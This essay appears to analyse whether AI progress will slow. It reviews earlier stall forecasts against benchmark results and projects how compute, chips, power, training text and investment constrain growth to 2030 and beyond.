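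A system also does not always need an automatic check while it is working. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems in October on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved with proofs of at most 12 pages. The systems wrote ordinary proofs, which thirty experts marked by hand. Wrong answers lost marks. On its own, Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none.

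So Astra did far better when no program could check its proofs than when one could. This is probably mainly because the First Proof problems were easier, since each was known to have a short solution, and because the systems did not have to translate anything into Lean. Training on checkable mathematics may also have taught the models skills that carry over to ordinary proofs. If so, such training can improve models on some tasks that laboratories cannot score. How far this extends is unclear, and the failures in open-ended research suggest that the models still lacked good scientific judgement in the summer of 2026.

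The timing and detail of feedback matter as well as its accuracy. AlphaEvolve gets a score for every small change to a program. Lean rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense, although a system can sometimes get earlier feedback by splitting the proof into smaller results and checking each one. A research project might not produce reliable feedback until it is finished, so RL could get very few bits of information per year of training from such projects, however much compute a company owned.

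People can make more problems checkable, though. Computers could not check solutions to most open problems in mathematics until people built Lean and wrote large parts of mathematics in it. Every result they add to its library makes later proofs easier to check. Software tests similarly let computers check code. Nobody has built an equivalent for judging whether a research question is worth pursuing, and AI reviewers might or might not become one.

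Better reliability and the use of tools have so far enabled AI systems to complete long procedures, and stronger models with bigger budgets have succeeded at some very large searches. AI has made less progress on open-ended research, at least in the few cases that anyone has tested carefully. If harder problems do slow AI progress, the slowdown is therefore likely to be uneven. Progress could remain fast in mathematics and programming but lag in fields where a good answer takes years to recognise.

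## Earlier predictions of a stall, checked against what happened

People have predicted for years that deep learning would soon run short of compute, data or ideas. Some gave dates and numbers that can be checked against the record. The best-known forecasts concern the cost of a single test, the growth of one input, or the limits of one training method. A forecaster could be right about any of these and still be wrong about AI as a whole.

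### The price of a better image classifier

The most detailed forecast comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). To find how performance relates to compute, the group searched 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and recognising names in text. Many papers gave few details of their compute, so the group used two measures: the number of operations a network needs to process one input, and the capacity of the training hardware multiplied by its running time.

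One earlier prediction of a stall was based on a theoretical minimum for training compute. Deep networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the dataset. Training compute rises with the product of the two, so ten times as many examples take 100 times as much compute. According to statistical theory, the error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times as much compute. If performance is the inverse of the error, compute rises with at least the fourth power of performance.

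Actual networks did much worse than this. On ImageNet, operations per image rose with about the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13.9), and hardware use rose with roughly the fourteenth power. The table shows what each exponent implies.

| Basis | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Compute needed to go from 11.5% to 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times as much | 28 times as much |
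| Operations per image | 9 | 512 times as much | 1,800 times as much |
| Training hardware | 14 | 16,000 times as much | 116,000 times as much |

In 2020 the best system's first guess was wrong for 11.5% of ImageNet's test images. Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing the error to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion, compared with about $1 million for the existing record. People often quote this projection together with the ninth power, but the ninth power gives only 1,800 times more compute. The 100,000-fold increase matches the exponent for training hardware.

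A less optimistic formula, in which compute grows exponentially with performance, fitted the data about as well. Under that formula, reaching 5% error would cost 10¹⁹ dollars. Even in the more optimistic formula, the exponents for object detection, translation and name recognition were around 50, so halving the error would take about 10¹⁵ times as much compute.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was becoming unsustainable, and that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or performance would stagnate. They also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.15-fold a year. If training compute had also grown fivefold a year, as it recently has for the largest models, the two together would have provided the missing factor of 100,000 in just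 under five years. The projection was therefore alarming mainly for anyone who expected methods not to improve or budgets not to grow.

### Did anyone reach 5% error?

Nobody has reached it on the original test. *CoCa* (2022) describes the record holder, a Google model that learns from images paired with text. Codesota (2026), a website that ranks models, still listed it first in April 2026 with an accuracy of 91.0% (an error of 9%), so the best score had not improved in almost four years. By the formulas above, cutting the error from 11.5% to 9% should have taken 9 to 31 times as much compute.

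Faulty labels are a better explanation for this than a shortage of compute, though it looks like the stall that Thompson and colleagues warned about. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, cites a study that found more than 5.8% of the labels in the validation set to be wrong. A system that recognised every object perfectly would disagree with those labels, so its measured error would be above 5%. Many other images show several things but have only one label, so a model that answers "barn" for a picture of an ox in front of a barn gets no credit if the label is "ox".

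*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) quotes a much higher estimate of label errors, about 20%, and reports that 15 to 21% of the images contain objects from several classes. If the 20% estimate is right, a model with 9% error must be reproducing many of the labellers' mistakes. Peychev and colleagues confirm that the best models have learned to exploit biases in the labels. Lowering the error to 5% would partly reward models for exploiting those biases further.

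Researchers have since relabelled much of the test so that naming any object in the picture counts as correct. By 2023 the best models got more than 95% right under this fairer rule, which meets the 5% error target. This doesn't refute the cost estimate, because the models of 2020 would also have scored better under the new rule.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models. Peychev and colleagues report that 298 of the 676 mistakes were correct answers, ambiguous cases or labelling faults. Peychev's group then sorted the errors of 962 models automatically and found that severe errors declined faster than the rise in accuracy suggested, so image recognition was still improving in ways the original test barely measured.

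Meanwhile, ImageNet had stopped being the goal. *VideoCoCa* (2022) mentions that CoCa scored 90.6% on ImageNet even when its main image-processing network had never trained on ImageNet pictures. CoCa's developers had adjusted only small layers that summarise the network's output. Nearly all of the record score was a by-product of general training on other images.

The 2020 projection therefore stands as a forecast about one benchmark, though largely for a reason it did not include. The broader warning, that limits on compute would soon constrain deep learning in many applications, has held up less well. The largest training runs now cost around $500 million, several hundred times the estimate for the ImageNet record of 2020. Companies paid that much for models that could write, program and answer questions, but nobody would have paid it to classify photographs slightly better. A cost curve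 for one task does not show what a different task will be worth. Thompson and colleagues also made their warning conditional on methods remaining inefficient, and methods have since become more efficient.

### CSET's forecast of a break in compute growth

Lohn and Musser made a narrower forecast in *AI and Compute* (CSET, 2022). They started from the same trend as Asya Bergal, in which the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (about 11.5-fold a year), and calculated what it would cost to continue.

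If the price of compute had stayed constant, the trend would have made a single training run as expensive as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. It would have overtaken the yearly cost of the Apollo programme, as a share of the economy, by October 2024 and passed US GDP in June 2026. Even if the compute available per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost would have passed GDP only eleven months later. The supply of chips would have run out before the money did, since by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every AI processor in every cloud data centre for three years.

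Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the compute trend would break within two or three years, and had perhaps already broken. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days of compute in 2020 (one petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), when the trend implied 20,000. The trend implied just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, for the end of 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs at just above that level, so developers reached it roughly four years late.

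The two also expected AI progress to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications. They wrote that it "will not grind to a halt", but doubted that greater efficiency could fully make up for slower growth in compute. By 2018, better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used by the largest models had grown 300,000-fold. CSET later repeated the argument in *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, adding that a shortage of talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most AI researchers.

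Part of Lohn and Musser's pessimism came from the belief that models had to become enormous. They used equations that OpenAI had published in 2020 to calculate the cost of a future GPT-4 with 17.5 trillion parameters. A single copy of the largest language model of the time, with 530 billion parameters, already had to be spread over 280 graphics cards, and they thought traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to further growth. Two months later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that following those equations led to models that were too large for their training data, so developers could use more compute without an equal increase in parameters.

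This forecast comes closest to testing whether slower growth in inputs slows progress. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold annual growth is about a third slower than 11.5-fold growth. If capability simply followed training compute, its growth should also have slowed by about a third. But the break probably came between 2018 and 2020, before most of today's measures of general capability begin, so there is little earlier data to compare the later years with.

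### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus magazine, and its title became a slogan for sceptics. He argued that deep learning recognises patterns but works poorly on anything unlike its training data. His examples included a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, and GPT-3 continuing a story about someone drinking cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice by writing that the drinker was dead.

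Marcus noted that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured how well models predicted words, not understanding. He argued that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", because models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary software do. His best evidence was a competition in late 2021 to play NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time. The best program built on explicit rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one.

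The essay sets no date or threshold, so its prediction is hard to judge. If the prediction was that larger models would soon stop getting better at reasoning, it was wrong. Chinchilla, which appeared the same month, did substantially better than Gopher on academic questions, and the gains since then have been far greater. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Better test scores cannot refute that weaker claim, because it allows any amount of progress short of general intelligence.

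His recommendation has fared better. Today's systems write programs, run them and check proofs in Lean, all of which are symbol manipulation by his definition. But a neural network trained on a great deal of text writes the programs, so the systems' success also supports the people he was criticising. The AI-written research papers that Kirgis and colleagues examined suggest that his complaint about reliability still applies.

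### Orion and the reports of late 2024

In November 2024 people inside the industry voiced doubts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and the field was now looking for the next thing. OpenAI employees told The Information, a technology news site, that the company's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better at programming at all. They and other researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic.

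Both Sutskever and the chief executives who denied any slowdown had a financial interest in the question. His new company had far less money than its rivals and would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale, while the chief executives were raising money for larger models.

In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) used the reports to forecast that explosive growth across the whole field might be ending. He wrote that the industry would have to change neural networks fundamentally or face a third AI winter.

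OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later withdrew it, so the reports of a disappointing product were accurate. But pretraining still worked, since the model improved as much as the scaling laws predicted. Larger pretraining runs were no longer worth the money because users did not value the improvement enough.

OpenAI had announced o1 two months before these reports, and reinforcement learning soon produced gains that had become more expensive to get from larger pretraining runs. Anyone who equated AI progress with progress in pretraining would have missed these gains. Sparks thought innovation could prevent a stall, but he expected that to require a fundamental change. Reasoning models still use the same kind of network as earlier models, with an additional stage of training.

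### What the measurements show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful here because it can keep rising after models have mastered its easier tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1's release and by about 25 in the 21 months after it. If the reports about Orion had been signs of a general slowdown, the second rise should have been smaller. Scores differ between Epoch AI's editions of the index, but only by tenths of a point.

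The other measures have also risen, though each has changed or run into its limits.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) | Tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 99.9% with different supporting software |
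| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 50 problems at first, 43 corrected ones later |

METR's figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, both from 2026. The increase from one hour to 16 is four doublings in the roughly fourteen months between the two models' releases. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which hardly affects the comparison. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its current tasks cannot show whether the horizon is still growing at that rate.

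ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules, which humans can do in all of them. This resembles the NetHack challenge that Marcus cited, and it tests what he said deep learning does badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both of Astra's scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the task to a model and manages what it remembers. The lower score comes from a standard harness, and the higher one, 99.9%, comes from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. Only the lower score should be compared with other models' scores, because comparing the higher one with an earlier standard result would mean counting a change of software as progress.

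FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Models at first solved about two or three out of 50 (5%), and Astra later solved 42 out of 43 (97.6%). Part of that rise may come from corrected answers and dropped problems, because Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. But corrections alone are very unlikely to explain a rise that large.

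These tests all have definite answers or scores. They are strong evidence against a general stall since 2022, but they leave out much of the work where AI has made less progress, such as choosing a good research question.

### How a full test imitates a stall

Test scores have to level off once models get nearly everything right. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) nevertheless takes slower gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, despite higher spending as a sign of diminishing returns and as evidence that AI is not improving itself. He notes that the yearly gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over roughly the same period.

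The gains were bound to shrink as scores approached 100%. The table shows an invented model whose odds of answering correctly double every year.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

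This model improves at a steady rate, yet its yearly MMLU gain falls from 16.7 points to 2.9, close to the decline that El Louadi reports. Steady progress and diminishing returns can therefore produce almost the same MMLU scores, so a shrinking gain is not enough to tell which one occurred.

El Louadi also presents a chart in which the loss falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He didn't measure this line but calculated it from the growth of compute and Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which is smooth, so the line would look smooth even if progress had sped up or slowed down. His point about rising spending is sounder, and agrees with the evidence that improvements take more research effort than they used to. But to measure how much the extra spending improved the models, he would need a test on which scores were not already close to the maximum.

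Errors in a test's answer key lower its ceiling further, as they did on ImageNet. METR's time horizon also has a ceiling. If METR kept its present tasks, several generations of better models might all score "at least 16 hours", and the chart would flatten as it would in a real stall. So when a curve levels off, it is worth checking whether newer models also stop improving on a harder test.

Saturation can also make progress look faster than it is. Researchers usually introduce a test when models fail it and replace it once models pass. Someone who looks only at the newest tests will therefore see steep rises from near zero, even if underlying progress has slowed. The ECI partly corrects for this by putting old and new tests on one scale, although the result depends on how Epoch AI combines them.

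### Fast forecasts that ran late

Optimists have also made poor predictions. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in his 2022 essay that no radiologist had been replaced. Employment doesn't directly test Hinton's forecast about performance, since a program that reads one type of scan well may still ignore the patient's history and make mistakes that no radiologist would. Still, his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong.

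Driverless cars arrived later than predicted for similar reasons. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. Waymo, its main American competitor, was already running driverless taxis in several cities by then, so the problem was hard but solvable. A car that handles 99% of situations can do well in a demonstration, but a driverless taxi also has to handle the rare situations, which have the fewest training examples.

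Some bold forecasts did succeed. Marcus also mocked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for predicting that computers would be able to read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Language models now do both routinely, though not always reliably.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is harder to judge because its main predictions, which El Louadi summarises as superhuman AI by 2027, are not due yet. Its supporting *Compute Forecast* projects that the compute available to the leading AI company will have grown 40-fold by December 2027. The forecast assumes that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share 1.5-fold a year. Together, these give growth of about 3.4-fold a year, or 38-fold in three years.

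*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates recent growth in laboratories' chips at about threefold a year. At that rate, compute would grow only 27-fold in three years and reach the 40-fold mark about four months late. So far, compute is only slightly behind the scenario. But the scenario's most dramatic steps depend on AI systems speeding up AI research, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. Progress could therefore fall well behind the scenario after 2026 even if the chips arrive nearly on time.

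For Hinton's and Musk's forecasts to come true, systems had to be dependable in ordinary use, where rare situations arise and mistakes can have serious consequences. The failed forecasts of a stall mostly underestimated test scores. A person could have been too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about radiology in the same year, because systems succeeded on most cases sooner than on nearly all of them.

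### How much the record proves

The four forecasts are a small sample, and a biased one, since they were chosen because they became famous. They were also not independent, as they were all about the same few years and much the same technology.

Even a complete list of earlier predictions would be weaker evidence than it seems. If each year since 2020 had an independent 10% chance of starting a stall, the chance of six years without one would still be 53%. With a yearly chance of 1%, it would be 94%. Six years without a stall therefore favour the 1% estimate over the 10% estimate by a factor of less than two. They are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 50%, which would have made six such years less than 2% likely.

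Nobody has yet tested the central claim that progress stalls when inputs stop growing. Training compute grew more slowly after 2020 than before, but still about fivefold a year, and research spending also rose. Progress under those conditions shows that the inputs had not run out and that developers could still use them, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

Three of the four forecasts went wrong in a similar way. Thompson and colleagues calculated the price of reaching a particular score, Marcus pointed to faults in the models of the time, and Sparks treated problems with pretraining as problems with AI as a whole. Each time, developers moved on to a different task, training recipe or stage of training. This pattern is a reason to discount the next claim that one method has reached its limit, but it is weaker evidence against a shortage that would affect every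 method at once, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Lohn and Musser's forecast about compute was the most successful of the four. They based it on a growth rate, a price and the size of the American economy, without needing a theory of intelligence.

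## How long the inputs can keep growing, and what a slowdown would do

Arithmetic like Lohn and Musser's, with newer figures, gives a rough idea of when growth in each input might slow. The table uses trends from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Level in 2030 if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4- to 5-fold | About 10²⁹ operations |
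| Combined computing power of leading AI chips | 2.3-fold | About 64 times the 2025 level |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1-fold | About 10 gigawatts |
| Training data for language models | 2.7-fold | Possibly more than all public human text |
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9-fold | About $200 billion |

Epoch AI sees no compelling reason why any of these trends must break before 2030. If they continue, the largest models in 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025.

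According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if it kept increasing fivefold a year. The forecasts summarised in the report suggest that compute could grow 125-fold by then without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data, but that is only 2.6-fold a year over five years. A forecast that compute will keep growing until 2030 is therefore consistent with a considerable slowdown.

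### Chips and memory

Most of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from using more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and faster chips. Epoch AI doubts that runs will get much longer than a few months, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake a company that trains for too long.

The growth rates in the first two rows of the table cannot both continue for ever. In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the installed total grows 2.3-fold, that share almost doubles every year. It would reach 10% after about two years and 40% after about four. According to Bengio and colleagues, a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company would therefore need all its chips for one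 run by some point between 2027 and 2029, unless it trained for longer or got more work out of each chip. After that, its training compute could grow only as fast as its stock of chips. Slowing from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold growth a year would cut the growth rate by almost half on a logarithmic scale.

Chip production could also speed up. Bengio and colleagues report that existing trends and technical possibilities would allow a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, ten times more than the current trend requires. They think component shortages will cause delays but not stop growth. A reader commenting on *Slowdown After 2028*, the 2025 forum post by Vladimir Nesov, estimates that AI used only 5 to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips. The reader adds that the supply of memory and chip packaging limited how fast AI could take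 up the rest. Once AI uses that spare capacity, growth will depend on building new factories.

### Power

The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts. A run of 10 gigawatts would use more than almost any single power station generates. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for 2030. They also mention planned sites of 1.2 gigawatts (OpenAI's Stargate) and more than 2 gigawatts (Meta's in Louisiana).

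A company doesn't need all of that power in one place. Google has already spread a training run over several data centres, and developers can add solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that don't depend on the grid. Bengio and colleagues judge that the American build-out is probably enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts, so they don't expect an energy shortage to stop growth in compute this decade. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. That would require a lot of new supply within a few years, and the time needed to build it may matter more than the amount of energy available.

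### Construction time

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made that argument for Epoch AI in 2025. They estimated how long a company has to wait between planning to invest in compute and using it.

| Investment | What the company must do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
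| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Re-equip an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. (Near the end, the article instead takes eight months as its main estimate and says that four is plausible.)

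A long wait would not slow growth if investors ordered everything in advance. Edelman and Ho think investors won't do this, because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. Investors prefer to pay for one stage, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide on the next. The longer each stage takes to build, the later that decision comes.

OpenAI had compute worth more than $15 billion in 2025, and its spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, Edelman and Ho expect that cluster around 2035, which implies that spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average. Each year, a dollar also buys 1.3 to 1.4 times as many operations as the year before, so compute would grow about twofold a year instead of threefold, a slowdown of about a third on a logarithmic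 scale.

The waits can be shortened. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. A company can also apply for permits before it has the money. Edelman and Ho added that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of their chips. That extension should end around when the limit on chip shares begins to matter, so growth in 2027 and 2028 will test the argument.

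### Text

Human writing will probably be the first input to run out. Epoch AI estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. The Qwen 3 models, released in spring 2025, were trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a dataset of that size grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach the lower estimate in about one year and the upper one in a little over three.

Bengio and colleagues give a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality text on the public internet. Qwen 3's dataset was already more than three times as large, so the lower figure must leave out much of the material that developers find useful. Estimates of how much text remains therefore depend heavily on what counts as good enough.

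Demand may also rise faster than the 20-token rule suggests. Nesov points out that mixture-of-experts models need more text for each active parameter. For a model that uses one thirty-second of its network at a time, he thinks the best ratio might be 240 tokens per active parameter. Training compute is about 6ND, so with D = 240N the number of tokens is

D = √(40C)

Nesov expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations to be possible in 2026. At his ratio of 240 tokens per parameter, it would need 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion under the 20-token rule. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion, more than the highest estimate of the stock of text. The ratio is partly guesswork, since Nesov combined a measurement on one model with results from another study. It is less doubtful that the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so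 if compute grows fivefold a year, each year's run needs 2.2 times as much text as the last.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In one experiment, repeating a dataset up to five times was almost as good as using the same amount of new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. Nesov suggests that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times might just about be enough for the larger run. But the experiment used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and one of his readers suspects that repetition works less well on huge datasets, which already contain the same ideas in many different wordings.

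Models can also generate text for training. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, as much as Qwen 3's dataset. Reinforcement learning gets much more training data from the same human text. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of problems with checkable answers to generate trillions of tokens. Images, video and audio might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, although a model learns less from a video frame than from a paragraph.

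Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of human text will not prevent growth in compute before 2030. This is convincing, because companies will have other data to train on, but it doesn't establish how much that training will improve their models. Training on generated text works best where a program can check the answers, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress most in subjects where such checks aren't possible.

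### Money

Nesov estimates that the cost of a frontier training system rises 2.35-fold a year. A 2026 system costs $22 billion to $28 billion, so a 2028 system would cost about $140 billion and a 2030 system about $770 billion. He thinks the 2028 system is "borderline plausible" but the 2030 system is not, unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is far lower, at $200 billion, largely because it assumes that the cost grows 1.9-fold a year and the difference compounds.

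Investors were still willing to pay in late 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest flotation on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is more than half the price of Nesov's 2028 system, but only about a tenth of the price of his 2030 system.

When spending stops rising, compute can still grow as chips get cheaper. Nesov estimates this growth at 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold now. He projects that training compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take about 22 years, until 2050. The reader who commented on chip production expects later growth of 1.56-fold a year, from more chips as well as better ones, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Another reader suggested that competition would reduce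 chipmakers' profits. Nesov replied that even if those profits vanished, the lower prices would shorten the wait by less than three years.

All of these figures describe a slowdown rather than a stall, because compute keeps growing in every one. Money and construction time will probably slow growth before power does, since companies can generate more electricity given enough money and time.

### GPT-5 and the limits of a simple compute story

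Training compute alone does not determine how capable a model is. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions.

If GPT-5 used half as much compute as GPT-4.5 and is still the better model, OpenAI's methods must have become more than twice as efficient in the six months between the two releases. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year, which is only a 1.7-fold gain in six months. Either methods were improving faster than that, or OpenAI also gained from reinforcement learning and better data, which an estimate based on pretraining doesn't capture.

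As GPT-5 shows, a company can train a smaller model and still make progress, so the size of the largest training run is an unreliable sign of a stall. Compute still mattered, because OpenAI's researchers needed chips to find and test the better methods. Total research compute is more useful for forecasting because it includes those experiments.

### From compute growth to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used total research compute in their forecast of November 2025. Their model starts from the two equations

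Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where Y is the time horizon, A the efficiency of algorithms, C training compute and E experimental compute. Write g for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so that g_A is the growth rate of A.

Dividing the second equation by A gives

g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. That means λg_E = βg_A, or

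g_A = (λ/β) g_E

The system tends towards this rate because a larger fraction speeds A up when it has fallen behind, and a smaller fraction slows it down when it has got ahead. At compute's current growth rate, half of any gap closes within months.

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on the product AC, whose growth rate is the sum of the two separate rates. If a 1% rise in AC lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, then

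g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A)

Now assume that companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate as the total, g, and substituting for g_A gives

g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

From 2019 to 2025, the growth rates of the time horizon (g_Y) and of compute (g) were both roughly constant. The exponents λ and β are constants, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, g_Y is proportional to g. Halving g, for example by slowing compute growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, would halve g_Y and double the time the horizon takes to double.

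Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. Together, these values give a factor of about 0.89, so the horizon grows almost as fast as compute.

The algebra is sound, but the historical data cannot confirm the model behind it, because two quantities that both grew steadily for six years will fit a proportional relationship whether or not one caused the other. The number of AI researchers also grew over those years. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version of the model that also counts human labour as an input. In that version, halving the growth of compute while staff kept growing as before would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They appear to have given labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute, and correcting this would bring the result closer to 50%.

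The assumption that γ stays constant matters more. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall in line with the slight levelling-off in their Llama and Qwen tests, the slowdown delayed AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

### When would AI complete a month-long task?

For their main projection, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported by The Information. Under these forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They project that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

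Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. A milestone that AI reaches before 2028 is hardly delayed.

The starting point has changed since then. The projection continued a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months. That trend would have raised the horizon from about two and a half hours in late 2025 to four or five hours by spring 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but AI was probably about a year ahead of the trend.

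A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a roughly 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. Recent doublings have taken about four months each. The table shows how long the same increase would take if compute growth had slowed immediately, and adds the next stage, from one month to a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Growth of compute, on a logarithmic scale | Time per doubling | From 16 to 167 hours | From 167 to 2,000 hours |
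|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Half as fast | 8 months | 27 months | 29 months |
| 3.7 times slower (Nesov's estimate once spending stops rising) | 15 months | 50 months | 53 months |

Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in mid-2027, mid-2028 or mid-2030, all earlier than the projected 2033. If growth in compute doesn't slow until 2028, AI might reach month-long tasks before the slowdown has any effect, and the slowdown would mainly delay year-long tasks. These dates are for software tasks at 50% reliability, so a company that needs dependable work would have to wait longer.

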